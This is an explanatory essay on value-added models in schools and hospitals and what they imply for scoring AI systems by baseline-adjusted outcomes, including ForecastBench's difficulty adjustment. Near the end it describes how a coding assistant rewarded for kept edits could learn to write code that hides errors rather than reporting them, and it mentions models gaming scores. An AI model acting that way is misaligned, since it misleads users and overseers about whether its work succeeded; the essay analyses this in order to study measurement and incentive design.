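# Lessons from value-added models for judging AI outputs by baseline-adjusted outcomes

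## How value-added models work and what they would measure in AI

A value-added model is a statistical method for judging teachers, schools or hospitals by results. It compares how students or patients did with how they would be predicted to do from their histories alone, and credits the difference to whoever taught or treated them. Economists developed the method for schools in the 1970s. American states and school districts later used it to evaluate individual teachers, and health services use a similar method to compare hospitals. The name comes from economics, where, as *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) explains, it means the amount each stage of production adds to a product's value.

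The same arithmetic works on AI systems. Suppose a company runs two AI assistants on its customers' requests. Assistant A resolves 70% of its requests and assistant B resolves 60%, but A gets mostly password resets, while B gets billing disputes. Based on the type of request and the customer's history, the company would have expected A to resolve 75% of its requests and B to resolve 50%. A is 5 percentage points below its expected rate and B is 10 points above, so B ranks higher after the adjustment.

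The baseline is the expected outcome, and the adjusted outcome is the actual outcome minus the baseline. An assistant's value added is its true causal effect on outcomes, relative to the average assistant. Nobody observes this effect directly. The adjusted outcome is an estimate of it, and most of the debate about value-added models is about how accurate that estimate is.

### Building the score

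Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, built scores for teachers in a large American school district from about 18 million test results, and their procedure is a fair guide to the method in general. They begin with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict a student's test score from the student's record and circumstances:

> test score = (weights × prior characteristics) + residual

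Last year's test score is the most important prior characteristic because, according to Koedel and colleagues, it roughly summarises everything that shaped the student up to that point, including family, ability and earlier teachers. Chetty and colleagues also include earlier absences and suspensions, age, gender, ethnicity, special-education status, English proficiency, class size, and the averages for the student's class and school. The weighted sum of these characteristics is the baseline, and the residual is the adjusted outcome for one student.

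Koedel and colleagues report that when test scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the weight on last year's score is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7, and ignoring other characteristics, a girl who scored 1.0 last year has a baseline of 0.7. If she scores 0.9 this year, her residual is +0.2. A simpler design, the gain-score model, sets the weight at 1 and subtracts last year's full score, which gives her −0.1. The results differ because a very high score is partly luck, and students who had that luck tend to score lower the next year whoever teaches them. A teacher with many high scorers can therefore look good under the first design and poor under the gain-score model.

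The estimated weights can also be biased. If the best teachers tend to get the students with the best records, a plain regression will attribute some of the teachers' effect to the records. The baseline for those students will then be too high, and their teachers will get too little credit. Chetty and colleagues avoid this by estimating the weights only from differences among students of the same teacher. This made little difference in their schools, where scores with and without the precaution had a correlation of 0.98, because most of the variation in students' records was within classrooms. The bias could easily be larger for an AI company. If it sends all hard requests to its strongest model, hard requests will have a high success rate, the baseline for them will be too high, and the strongest model will look ordinary. If no model gets a mixture of hard and easy requests, the company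 can't estimate the right weight from differences within a model.

Researchers then average the residuals over each teacher's students, class by class and year by year. Chetty and colleagues predict a teacher's average residual in a given year from the same teacher's averages in other years. They give nearby years more weight because teaching quality drifts. They also move the prediction towards the average teacher because the yearly averages are noisy, an adjustment called shrinkage. In their data, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises scores by about 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.10 in English.

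A teacher's score has to be calculated without data from the year it is used to predict. Suppose a hundred teachers are equally skilled, and in 2005 some of their classes happen to do well on the test and others badly. If the 2005 results go into the teachers' scores, the teachers with lucky classes get high scores, and checking those scores against the 2005 results will show that high-scoring teachers had high-achieving classes, even though the teachers do not differ in skill. Chetty and colleagues explain that the same errors would appear on both sides of the regression equation. If 2005 is left out, the scores predict nothing about that year's results, as they should, since the teachers are equally skilled. Likewise, to find out whether B's +10 reflects more than luck, the company with two assistants has to look at weeks that did not contribute to it.

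A score that passes this check predicts results, but it may not measure what the teacher caused. A teacher who gets easier classes every year, in ways the records miss, will have good residuals every year, so the forecast will be accurate even if the teaching didn't cause the good results.

### What a mean residual contains

Chetty and colleagues write a student's residual as the sum of the teacher's value added, a shock common to the whole class, and variation particular to the student. They also warn that the parts unrelated to teaching may be correlated with who teaches whom. It helps to separate the part of this that recurs from the part that does not:

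> mean residual = value added + persistent bias + one-period bias + noise

A teacher's value added is how much more their students learned than they would have with an average teacher. For an AI model, it is the extra share of requests resolved because this model answered instead of the average model in the comparison.

Bias persists when the same sorting recurs every period and the baseline doesn't account for it. For example, a principal who trusts one teacher with children from troubled homes will probably do so again next year. If the records don't include trouble at home, that teacher's residuals will be too low each year. Similarly, if senior engineers prefer a certain coding assistant, it will beat a baseline built only from task type every month, because those engineers write clearer requests and can repair half-right answers.

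One-period bias shifts the results for a whole class or a whole month and then goes away. For example, a teacher may have three boys one year who provoke each other, or there may be drilling outside on the day of the test. Similarly, an AI model launched in the week of a billing outage may receive many complaints that no assistant could have resolved.

Noise is chance variation in individual cases, such as a student sleeping badly before a test or a customer closing the chat window before confirming that a fix worked.

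More data reduces some of these parts but not others. Adding students in the same class reduces noise but not one-period bias, while adding years reduces both. No amount of data removes persistent bias, and because it recurs, it even helps a score pass the check against a left-out year. Assistant B's +10 might consist of 4 points of value added, 3 of persistent bias, 2 of one-period bias and 1 of noise. It might also consist of −2 points of value added and 9 of persistent bias, with the same one-period bias and noise. The two cases can't be distinguished from the +10 alone.

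### Early history, and the hospital version

Chetty and colleagues credit the economists Hanushek (1971) and Murnane (1975) with pioneering the approach. In *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement*, Hanushek used records of individual third graders in one school district to ask, among other things, "do teachers count?" Earlier studies had given ambiguous answers, which Hanushek blamed largely on the lack of data that followed individual students. Murnane took up similar questions in *The impact of school resources on the learning of inner city children*. Neither study set up a system for grading teachers.

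That step came from outside economics. William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, had a doctorate in statistics and quantitative genetics. In the early 1980s the state's governor wanted merit pay for teachers, and Sanders read an article listing statistical reasons why it could not be based on student test scores. Education Week (2000) reports that Sanders and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office "more on a lark than anything else" and proposed a mixed model, a method developed by an animal breeder at Cornell University. Breeders face a similar problem, because to estimate how much a bull adds to its daughters' milk yield, they have to allow for the different farms where the daughters live. Sanders and McLean tried the method on three years of test scores from Knox County.

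Tennessee adopted the method about a decade later, after a coalition of small rural districts sued the state and the lawsuit led to a general reform of its schools. Kupermintz recounts that the legislature, under pressure from business, wanted evidence of yearly improvement "measured down to the classroom level" and chose Sanders's model to provide it. The state began using the system in 1993, and Sanders and Horn (1994) described it in *The tennessee value-added assessment system (TVAAS)*.

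Hospital scores use a similar adjustment. A regression on age, diagnosis and other illnesses estimates each patient's probability of dying in an average hospital. Adding these probabilities for all of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, and the usual score is observed deaths divided by expected deaths. A ratio below 1 means fewer patients died than expected. Expected deaths serve the same purpose as the predicted test score. They account for differences in patients, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have many deaths however good its care.

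The ratio of observed to expected deaths can give a different impression from the difference between them. If a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 expected deaths and 40 observed deaths, its ratio is 0.8 and its death rate is 1 percentage point below the baseline. If a small hospital has 100 low-risk patients, 1 expected death and 2 observed deaths, its death rate is only 1 point above the baseline, but its ratio is 2.0. Ratios vary widely when expected counts are low, because a single extra death can double them.

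### Who and what an AI score would be about

Most of the parts have an obvious counterpart in AI.

| | School | Hospital | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the score | A teacher | A hospital | A model version, with its instructions and tools |
| Case | One student's school year | One patient's stay | One request or task |
| Known beforehand | Past test scores, absences | Age, diagnosis, other illnesses | Type of request, the user's past results |
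| Outcome | End-of-year test score | Death or survival | A resolved request, a kept code edit, a rating |
| Baseline | Predicted score with an average teacher | Probability of death in an average hospital | Chance of success with an average model |

In the AI column, the prediction should use only information recorded before the model's first reply, which is what "known beforehand" means here. The length of a conversation and the user's tone in the fifth message are both good predictors of whether a request ends well, but the model's earlier replies can affect them. If those replies annoyed the user, a baseline that adjusts for the annoyance would not count it against the model.

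The bottom row uses an average as the point of comparison. This is natural for teachers, because nearly every child has one, but someone with a question for an AI model could have used a search engine, asked a colleague or done without. If all the models are poor, one can have positive value added relative to the others and still leave its users worse off than if they had used no model. A company that wants to know whether its AI helps at all needs to compare against the outcome without any AI, which can't be learned from data on other models' results.

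Koedel and colleagues point out that parents may respond to a child's teacher by helping more or less at home, and since researchers cannot measure this, its effect is included in the teacher's score. AI users probably respond to models in a similar way. Those who have learned to distrust a model will check its answers, and their checking raises the model's success rate even though its answers are no better.

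The scores so far have been for a model version, which may handle thousands of requests a day. Developers might also want to score a single output, for instance to decide which of a model's answers to reinforce in training. They would subtract the baseline in the same way, but usually from only one outcome. If the baseline for a request is 75%, an answer gets either +25 points for resolving it or −75 for failing. Even an excellent answer gets −75 if the customer's connection drops. This chance variation is typically 43 points, several times any plausible difference in quality between two competing models. Averaged over 10,000 requests that succeed or fail independently, it falls to about 0.4 points, so a real difference of 5 points is easy to see.

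Teachers also have only one outcome per student per year, but nobody uses one student's residual to judge one lesson. Reinforcement learning does use adjusted outcomes for single outputs. It subtracts a baseline from each reward and averages out the noise over a very large number of outputs. That may be good enough for training, but a single adjusted outcome is very weak evidence of whether a particular answer was good.

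### Forecasting scores adjusted for difficulty

At least one prominent AI evaluation already adjusts scores for the cases each model received. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 questions about future events every two weeks. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. ForecastBench grades each answer by its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

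Raw Brier scores depend heavily on the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a forecaster who knows only the base rate *b* of an event has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time and 0.25 for coin tosses. A model that knows only base rates and answers only questions about rare events will therefore outrank a model with enough skill to cut its error on coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

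*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares Murphy's own forecasting system with xAI's Grok 4.20 on an accuracy index from 0 to 100. Murphy's system scored 73.3 and Grok scored 70.5, but Grok had answered only the earlier of two batches of questions. On that batch, Murphy's system scored 71.9, so half of the 2.8-point gap came from the questions, and the remaining 1.4 points could easily have been chance. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), using a panel of seven models, attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. These figures are a strong argument for adjusting for question difficulty, but they also mean that a small error in the adjustment can be larger than the difference between models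 it is supposed to reveal.

ForecastBench's adjustment, as Murphy sets it out, is

> adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

where adding back the average only keeps the numbers on the familiar scale. For market questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Say the market put an event at 90%, a model put it at 80%, and it happened. The model's Brier score is 0.04, the market's is 0.01, and the model is 0.03 worse than the reference. On another question the market stood at 40%, the model at 50%, and the event again happened. Now the model's score is 0.25 and the market's 0.36, so the model is 0.11 better. The raw scores favour the first forecast and the adjusted scores favour the second.

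Questions from data series have no market price, so the institute fits each Brier score on them as the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question's difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the adjustment became necessary once different forecasters had answered different questions. The fit links two such forecasters through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them. Chetty and colleagues compare teachers across schools in the same way, using teachers who have worked in more than one school as the link. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler version for multiple-choice forecasts, subtracting the mean Brier score of the systems that answered the question.

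The market price is recorded before the event, but its error is known only afterward. Unlike a school's baseline, the one ForecastBench subtracts is another forecaster's result on the same case, so luck that affected both forecasters cancels out. A school would have to teach the same child twice in the same year to do that. Most deployed AI systems are in the school's position because a customer's request normally gets one answer, so their baselines have to come from the characteristics of the request.

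The method is public, and in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined its scoring code and 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.67. Subtracting the market's whole error therefore takes off too much on hard questions and makes forecasters who answered many of them look better than they are. The gain-score model has the same problem, because the weight is fixed at 1, while the data here suggest about two-thirds. This hardly matters in the comparison that gets the most attention, which is between the market and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Dominus calculates that a correction would move the superforecasters' margin over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

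Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score had dropped by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The score uses the 0–100 index that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, which includes the average difficulty of all questions. That average had risen by 37%, while the superforecasters' margin over the market had not changed.

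How far such scores can be extrapolated is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute compared them with newer systems through chains of intermediate models, and it warns that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline was a snapshot of people working largely alone. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the adjustment corrects for which questions the superforecasters answered in 2024 but cannot supply the forecasts they would make now.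 The institute planned to collect new forecasts from them in the autumn of 2026.

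## The main positions on judging quality by adjusted outcomes

People argued about judging teachers by results before value-added models existed. In *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023) cite a 1917 article by Pittenger, who listed three things a school could measure about a teacher: training and credentials, conduct in the classroom, and what the students achieved. Pittenger thought achievement would be the ideal basis if someone could measure all the results of teaching and isolate one teacher's share of them, but nobody could do either in 1917.

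Value-added models are meant to separate a teacher's effect on students' test scores from other influences. Researchers disagree about how well the models do this and how schools should use the results, and most hold one of four views. Each view has a counterpart among people who build AI systems. These developers can judge an AI model by its scores on standard tests before release, which serve as its credentials, by expert reviews of its answers, or by deployment outcomes, meaning anything recorded after real use, such as a kept code edit or a resolved request.

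### Act on the scores, imperfect as they are

The case for acting on adjusted outcomes starts from how poorly credentials predict teachers' performance. American school districts have traditionally screened teachers by their certificates and then given nearly all of them tenure after two or three years. *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job* (Gordon, Kane and Staiger, 2006) studied about 150,000 students a year in Los Angeles. After adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier scores, it found no statistically significant difference in achievement between students of certified and uncertified teachers. Teachers within each group differed a great deal. The gap between a median teacher and one at the 75th percentile was about five times the gap between the average certified and the average uncertified teacher.

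A teacher's own early results were far more informative. Gordon and colleagues ranked new teachers by their adjusted outcomes over two years, then looked at their students' results in the third. Students of bottom-quarter teachers lost an average of 5 percentile points relative to similar students, while those of top-quarter teachers gained 5. For comparison, students placed in much smaller classes in a Tennessee experiment gained about 5 points, and cutting classes that far takes 38% more teachers.

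They add that having a top-quarter teacher rather than a bottom-quarter one four years in a row would close the 34-point gap between black and white students "if the effects were to accumulate". Hanushek and Rivkin (2012), in *The Distribution of Teacher Quality and Implications for Policy*, assume in their main calculations that 70% of what a student gains from a good teacher lasts. If 70% of each year's gain carries over to the next, four years would close roughly 25 points of the gap, and if 40% does, roughly 16.

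On this evidence, Gordon and colleagues proposed that schools let people without certificates teach, then deny tenure to those who did badly in their first two years unless the district approved an exception. Principals' and parents' assessments would also count. Hanushek (2009), in *Teacher Deselection*, asked what would happen if schools systematically removed their least effective teachers. Hanushek and Rivkin later estimated that replacing the worst 5–8% with average teachers would raise American achievement by at least 0.4 standard deviations on international tests. That looks optimistic because the replacement improves the average teacher by only about 0.03 standard deviations of student achievement, so the yearly gains have to add up over thirteen grades with almost no loss. If 30% of the accumulated gain fades each year, the total is about 0.1. The estimate also assumes that schools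 know who their worst teachers are.

Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues (2010), in the Brookings Institution task group report *Evaluating Teachers*, concede that value-added scores measure teachers only roughly, but conclude that the scores must be good but don't have to be perfect. A teacher's scores in successive years typically have a correlation of about 0.35, so only about a third of the teachers in the top quarter one year are there again the next. College admission tests predict first-year grades about equally well, and selective colleges rely on them because little else does better. Professional baseball players' batting averages have a correlation of 0.36 from one season to the next, and managers still look at them.

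Glazerman and colleagues also think critics count only one kind of mistake. Suppose a district has 100 new teachers, of whom 20 are truly ineffective, and its tenure standard leads it to dismiss 12 of those 20 along with 12 good teachers. Half the dismissals are mistakes, which will seem indefensible to the staff. But if the replacements are no better or worse than the original hundred, about 5 of the 24 will be ineffective. Together with the 8 ineffective teachers who remain, the district will have about 13, down from 20. Giving everyone tenure also leads to mistakes, and those harm students. Glazerman and colleagues caution that replacements may be scarce, and they would not use value added alone.

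This argument is stronger for AI than for teachers. A company that retires a good model by mistake loses some quality but doesn't end anyone's career, so it can set the cutoff wherever it serves users best.

Teams at Meta and at Cursor, which makes a code editor, train models on users' behaviour. They argue that real users reveal what paid annotators and simulated users miss. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the general case in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward, which often reflects a person's opinion of an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. They argue that it limits the model, which cannot discover strategies that its graders fail to appreciate. They propose basing rewards on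 the consequences of the model's actions instead. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Users would say whether they were satisfied, and the system would use their feedback to adjust which signals it learns from.

Schools have long used exam results to judge teaching, and the results have the same defect when used to reward an AI tutor. A tutor whose users would have passed anyway gets a high reward for doing nothing, so the reward should be adjusted for a baseline.

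### Leave judgements of individuals to experts

Most opponents of scoring individual teachers do not object to value-added models as a research tool. In *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*, a 2010 paper for the Economic Policy Institute think tank, Baker, Barton and colleagues accept that value-added comparisons are fairer than comparisons of raw scores. They opposed plans in some states to give test scores up to half the weight in decisions about teachers' evaluation and pay.

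Baker and colleagues give much the same evidence of instability as Glazerman and colleagues. In five large districts, fewer than a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there the next, and another third had dropped to the bottom 40%. In another study, one year's ratings predicted between 4% and 16% of the variation in the next year's, a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4. The two groups agree on the number, but Glazerman and colleagues compare it with performance measures in other jobs, while Baker and colleagues compare it with the ordinary idea that a good teacher stays good from one year to the next.

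Pivovarova, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger (2016), writing in *Kappan*, describe the case of Sheri Lederman, who had taught in New York for 18 years and was excellent by all other accounts. She scored 14 out of 20 one year and 1 out of 20 the next, and she sued the state and won. Pivovarova and her colleagues also criticize the models as opaque. Neither teachers nor administrators seem to understand them, so a teacher with a low score has no idea what to change.

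Baker and colleagues also doubt that the baseline captures enough. Students from poor families tend to lose reading skill over the summer, while those from better-off families may gain. Schools that test every spring therefore count these summer changes as part of the teacher's effect. Baker and colleagues cite research finding that three-quarters of the schools ranked in the bottom fifth would not have been there if the ranking had accounted for learning outside school. Tutors and other teachers also affect the results.

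They would base evaluation mainly on the judgement of trained supervisors and peers, who would visit classrooms or watch videos and look at lesson plans and students' work. Gains in test scores would serve as supporting evidence.

The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) took a similar position. Its council set eight technical requirements for using value-added scores and warned that most evaluations cannot meet them. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who contributed to the statement, lists them in the National Education Policy Center's *Just Released*. Among other things, a school needs several years of data from enough students, and tests that cover what the teacher taught and stay comparable over time. It must also publish margins of error, watch for unintended consequences, and never use the scores alone. Any material departure from the requirements "should preclude" using the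 scores.

By contrast, Mathematica's *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) argues that most models in use easily meet the same list. Both readings are possible because the council put few numbers on its terms. A district with three years of data and published margins of error can claim to comply, while a critic can still demand separate evidence for each way the district uses the scores.

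The Brookings Institution's *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* objects that AERA called classroom observation and peer review promising without citing evidence. Traditional evaluations do have a poor record of distinguishing better teachers from worse ones. Glazerman and colleagues describe a study of twelve districts in which those using more than two ratings still gave 94% of their teachers one of the top two. The response adds that the alternatives predict students' test results less well than value added does. This point is weaker than it seems, because value-added scores are calculated from test results and so should predict them better.

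*Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016), a journal article on the controversy, collects studies in which observers' ratings of teachers and value-added scores correlated below 0.4. These low correlations do not show which measure is inaccurate. Two measures of the same quality would correlate no higher than 0.4 if each had a reliability of 0.4, that is, if only 40% of the variance in its scores came from lasting differences between teachers.

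The nearest view in AI is that people who know a subject should judge the answer or the steps that led to it. A doctor can tell the same day whether a model's advice is sound, whatever later happens to the patient. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check. They thought this would work better where outcomes take years to arrive and would leave less room for gaming, which means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Silver and Sutton's objection applies fully here, because a reviewer who cannot follow a correct argument will mark it down, and this will happen more often as models improve.

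### The American Statistical Association's statement

People on several sides cite the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), and it is easy to cite selectively. The association wrote that it did not mean to "promote or condemn specific uses" of the models. One education writer complained that the statement was "spineless". The ASA's executive director later explained in *ASA at 175* (Wasserstein, 2014) that the association promotes sound statistical practice and does not set education policy.

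The association endorsed the "wise use" of data, statistical models and designed experiments. It wanted expert statisticians to develop the models, and every score to be reported with a measure of its precision and a discussion of its assumptions, particularly where the stakes are high. It warned that value-added models "typically measure correlation, not causation", so some of what they attribute to a teacher may have other causes. Rankings can change substantially with a different model or test. More years of data reduce the standard errors but do not correct persistent bias, such as when a model undervalues the same teacher every year.

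The association also reported evidence in the models' favour. In the few studies that assigned teachers to classes at random, earlier scores correlated positively with later gains, though the correlation was generally below 0.5. The association thought the models could help compare teacher-training programmes, because averaging over many teachers makes the estimates more stable.

Critics often cite the American Statistical Association's figure that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores. In *KrazyTA Deconstructs VAM and ASA*, a post on a blog hostile to the method, KrazyTA (2014) asks why economists ignore the other 86% to 99%. The association added that the figure does not mean teachers have little effect. Shares of variance look small because variance is a squared quantity. If teachers account for 2% of it, a teacher one standard deviation better than average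 raises scores by √0.02, or 0.14 standard deviations, which is what Chetty and colleagues found for mathematics. At 1% the effect is 0.10, and at 14% it is 0.37. Hanushek and Rivkin estimate that replacing a mathematics teacher at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th would move a student from the middle of the distribution to the 58th percentile in one year.

The association also wrote that most opportunities for improvement lie in "system-level conditions". That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the percentages, because family background, which schools can do little about, accounts for much of the variance in test scores.

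Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff published a reply, and KrazyTA's post reproduces its last paragraph in full. They wrote that recent experiments and quasi-experiments had dealt with many of the association's important concerns, but named two that remained. The first was that teachers might teach to the test or cheat if schools used the scores for high-stakes decisions, and there was not yet enough evidence to tell how serious this would be. The second was that principals' evaluations, students' ratings or classroom observations might predict a teacher's long-term effects better than value added does. These are large concessions from the method's best-known defenders, because they leave open both whether to attach rewards to the scores and whether experts would judge teachers better than the scores do.

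*Value-Added Models (VAMs)* disputes that the experiments settled the question of causation. Random assignment within a school cannot remove the influence of the school or its neighbourhood, and the article quotes researchers on one of the main experiments who admitted that they could not vouch for comparisons between schools. But the article also says that the American Statistical Association opposes using the scores for consequential decisions, which the association's statement does not do. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* more accurately describes the statement as an account of the models' strengths and weaknesses rather than a verdict for or against them.

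### Trust scores that random assignment has checked

Comparisons between schools are more reliable where oversubscribed schools offer places by lottery. Winners and losers are alike on average, even in ways that aren't recorded, so a later difference in their average test scores can be attributed to the offer. In *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (2017), Joshua Angrist, Peter Hull, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters used Boston's school lotteries to check whether conventional value-added scores predicted these differences. The scores were biased, but in simulations, school officials who acted on them still raised achievement substantially.

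Other lotteries have given more favourable results. Education Next's *Do Value-Added Estimates Identify Causal Effects of Teachers and Schools?* cites Deming (2014), who found that the value-added scores of schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, predicted lottery results without bias. It also cites Bifulco (2012), who studied two magnet schools and got similar results with and without the lottery, as long as the comparison accounted for students' earlier achievement. Because the results vary by city, it makes little sense to ask whether value-added scores are biased in general. People who take this view instead estimate the bias in a particular set of scores and correct for it.

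Angrist and colleagues do this by combining the two kinds of estimate. A simplified version works as follows. Assistant B in the customer-service example was 10 points above its baseline. Suppose this comes from so many requests that noise is negligible, but that experiments with other assistants have shown adjusted outcomes to be off by about 6 points in either direction. The company now sends a small sample of requests at random either to B or to an average assistant, and B does 4 points better, with a standard error of 3. Each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared error, so the experiment counts four times as much:

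> combined estimate = (1 × 10 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5.2 points

The combined estimate has a typical error of 2.7 points, slightly less than that of the experiment alone. For a third assistant that has never been in an experiment, the company at least knows to allow for an error of about 6 points in its score. The Boston method is more elaborate, partly because many students who win a place go elsewhere.

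AI companies are in a much better position than school districts to make fair comparisons. Paufler and Amrein-Beardsley found in 2014 that schools rarely assign students to teachers at random, whereas an AI company can run an A/B test that randomly assigns any fraction of its requests to one of two models. Randomising makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't make the outcome a better measure of quality. If users tend to accept wrong answers that sound confident, even a flawless A/B test that measures acceptance will favour the more confident model.

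### Measure outcomes but do not reward them

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. In one of the essay's examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their students' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. Campbell still thought test scores could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence rather than at the scores.

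Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem at American employment offices. When the Department of Labor rewarded the offices for finding people jobs, counsellors favoured unskilled jobs that were easy to get and might not last over training programmes. They also concentrated on clients who could have found work without help. Subtracting a baseline would have solved part of this problem. Placing a client with a 90% chance of finding work would have earned the office almost no credit, at least where the records were good enough to predict that chance. But an unskilled job would still have counted as much as a good one.

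Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewards can do harm even if nobody cheats. They consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher's two tasks might be to teach what is on the test, which the school measures, and to teach students to ask and pursue their own questions, which the school has no measure of. The teacher likes the job and, without any bonus, spends 10 hours a week preparing for each task.

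The school now offers a bonus for test results, and the teacher responds by adding 4 hours to the first task. Some of this time comes out of the second. Let *k* be the number of hours lost there for each hour added to the measured task, and suppose it is 0.5. The teacher then spends 14 hours on the test material and 8 on the students' own questions. If an hour is worth *v*₁ to the students on the measured task and *v*₂ on the unmeasured one, then

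> gain to students = extra measured hours × (*v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂)

With *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 3, the gain is 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2, so the students are worse off even though their test results have gone up. If *k* were 0.2, the same bonus would leave them better off by 1.6.

Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus divides the same difference, *v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂, by a term that grows with the noise in the measure and the employee's dislike of risk. Less noise justifies a larger bonus only if the difference is positive. If it is negative, the school should pay a salary with no bonus, even with a perfect measure of test material, so better statistics do not answer this objection.

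The argument depends on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward. If the teacher would otherwise neglect both tasks, the bonus takes no effort away from the unmeasured one. *k* can also be negative, because students who have mastered the basics may be easier to teach to think for themselves. In that case, a bonus for the basics improves both. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest.

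Training an AI model can involve the same trade-off, even though models don't run short of hours. Suppose a developer rewards a coding assistant for edits that programmers keep, but doesn't measure whether the code will be easy to change two years later. Much of what the assistant learns will help with both. But it might also learn to write code that hides errors instead of reporting them, since programmers are more likely to keep an edit that appears to work. A teacher may keep doing unmeasured work out of conscience. The equivalent in a model is any good habits it learned in earlier training, which further training on a narrow reward could erode.

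A developer who followed Campbell would record deployment outcomes, use them to find problems, and keep them out of the reward. But even with outcomes out of the reward, a company that tries many versions of a model and always releases the one that scores best on them selects for whatever raises the score, though more slowly than training would.

### Where the four views meet and part

Everyone quoted here agrees that adjusted outcomes contain some information about quality, and that anyone who uses them should say how uncertain the estimates are. None of them would rank teachers by raw test scores or decide a teacher's future on a value-added score alone. By 2015, Koedel and colleagues saw the research converging on several important points.

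Researchers agree less on what to do. Pivovarova and colleagues surveyed 67 researchers who had published on value-added models, and 33 replied. Most of those who replied could imagine attaching high-stakes consequences to the scores under certain conditions, but only two thought it possible at the time. Because about half did not reply, the survey is a rough guide to expert opinion. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues describe a survey published in 2020 in which scholars in economics, education and quantitative methods interpreted the same evidence differently.

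Some of the disagreement is about noise, which is where AI differs most from teaching. A teacher may have one class a year, while an AI model may handle thousands of requests a day, so much of Baker and colleagues' case would no longer apply to a model whose scores barely moved from month to month. More data does not reduce sorting, the tendency of some teachers or models to get systematically easier cases, which is why some people insist on lotteries and A/B tests. Experts can help most with the choice of outcome. If programmers can't tell good code from bad, their keeping an edit isn't evidence that the code is good, and neither more data nor randomisation will change that.

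The response to incentives is the hardest question to settle in advance. As the American Statistical Association pointed out, the studies that found value-added scores predictive took place in districts where little depended on the scores, and teachers may behave differently once their jobs depend on them. One can accept outcomes for one use and reject them for another without contradiction. For example, a company could choose between two models by their outcomes in an A/B test and still refuse to train either model on those outcomes.

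## How much of an adjusted outcome is noise

Teachers' value-added scores in successive years typically have a correlation of about 0.35. The correlation depends on how much teachers really differ, how much whole classes vary for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and how much luck affects each student's result.

Suppose every teacher in a district has taught the same number of classes of the same size. Leaving persistent bias aside for now, a teacher's score is the sum of their value added, the average of the shocks that hit their classes (such as drilling outside during a test), and the average of the chance variation in their students' results. If these parts are unrelated, their variances add up. Averaging several independent shocks divides their variance by the number of shocks. The share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between teachers is therefore

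> reliability = variance of value added / (variance of value added + class-shock variance / number of classes + student variance / number of students)

where the number of students is the total over all of a teacher's classes.

Chetty and colleagues estimate that value added in mathematics has a standard deviation of 0.14. If, for illustration, class shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 and individual students' results have one of 0.5, the reliability with a single class of 25 is 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.5. About half of the variance in scores is then noise.

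| Data on each teacher | Variance from class shocks | Variance from students | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class of 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| 1 class of 75 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.60 |
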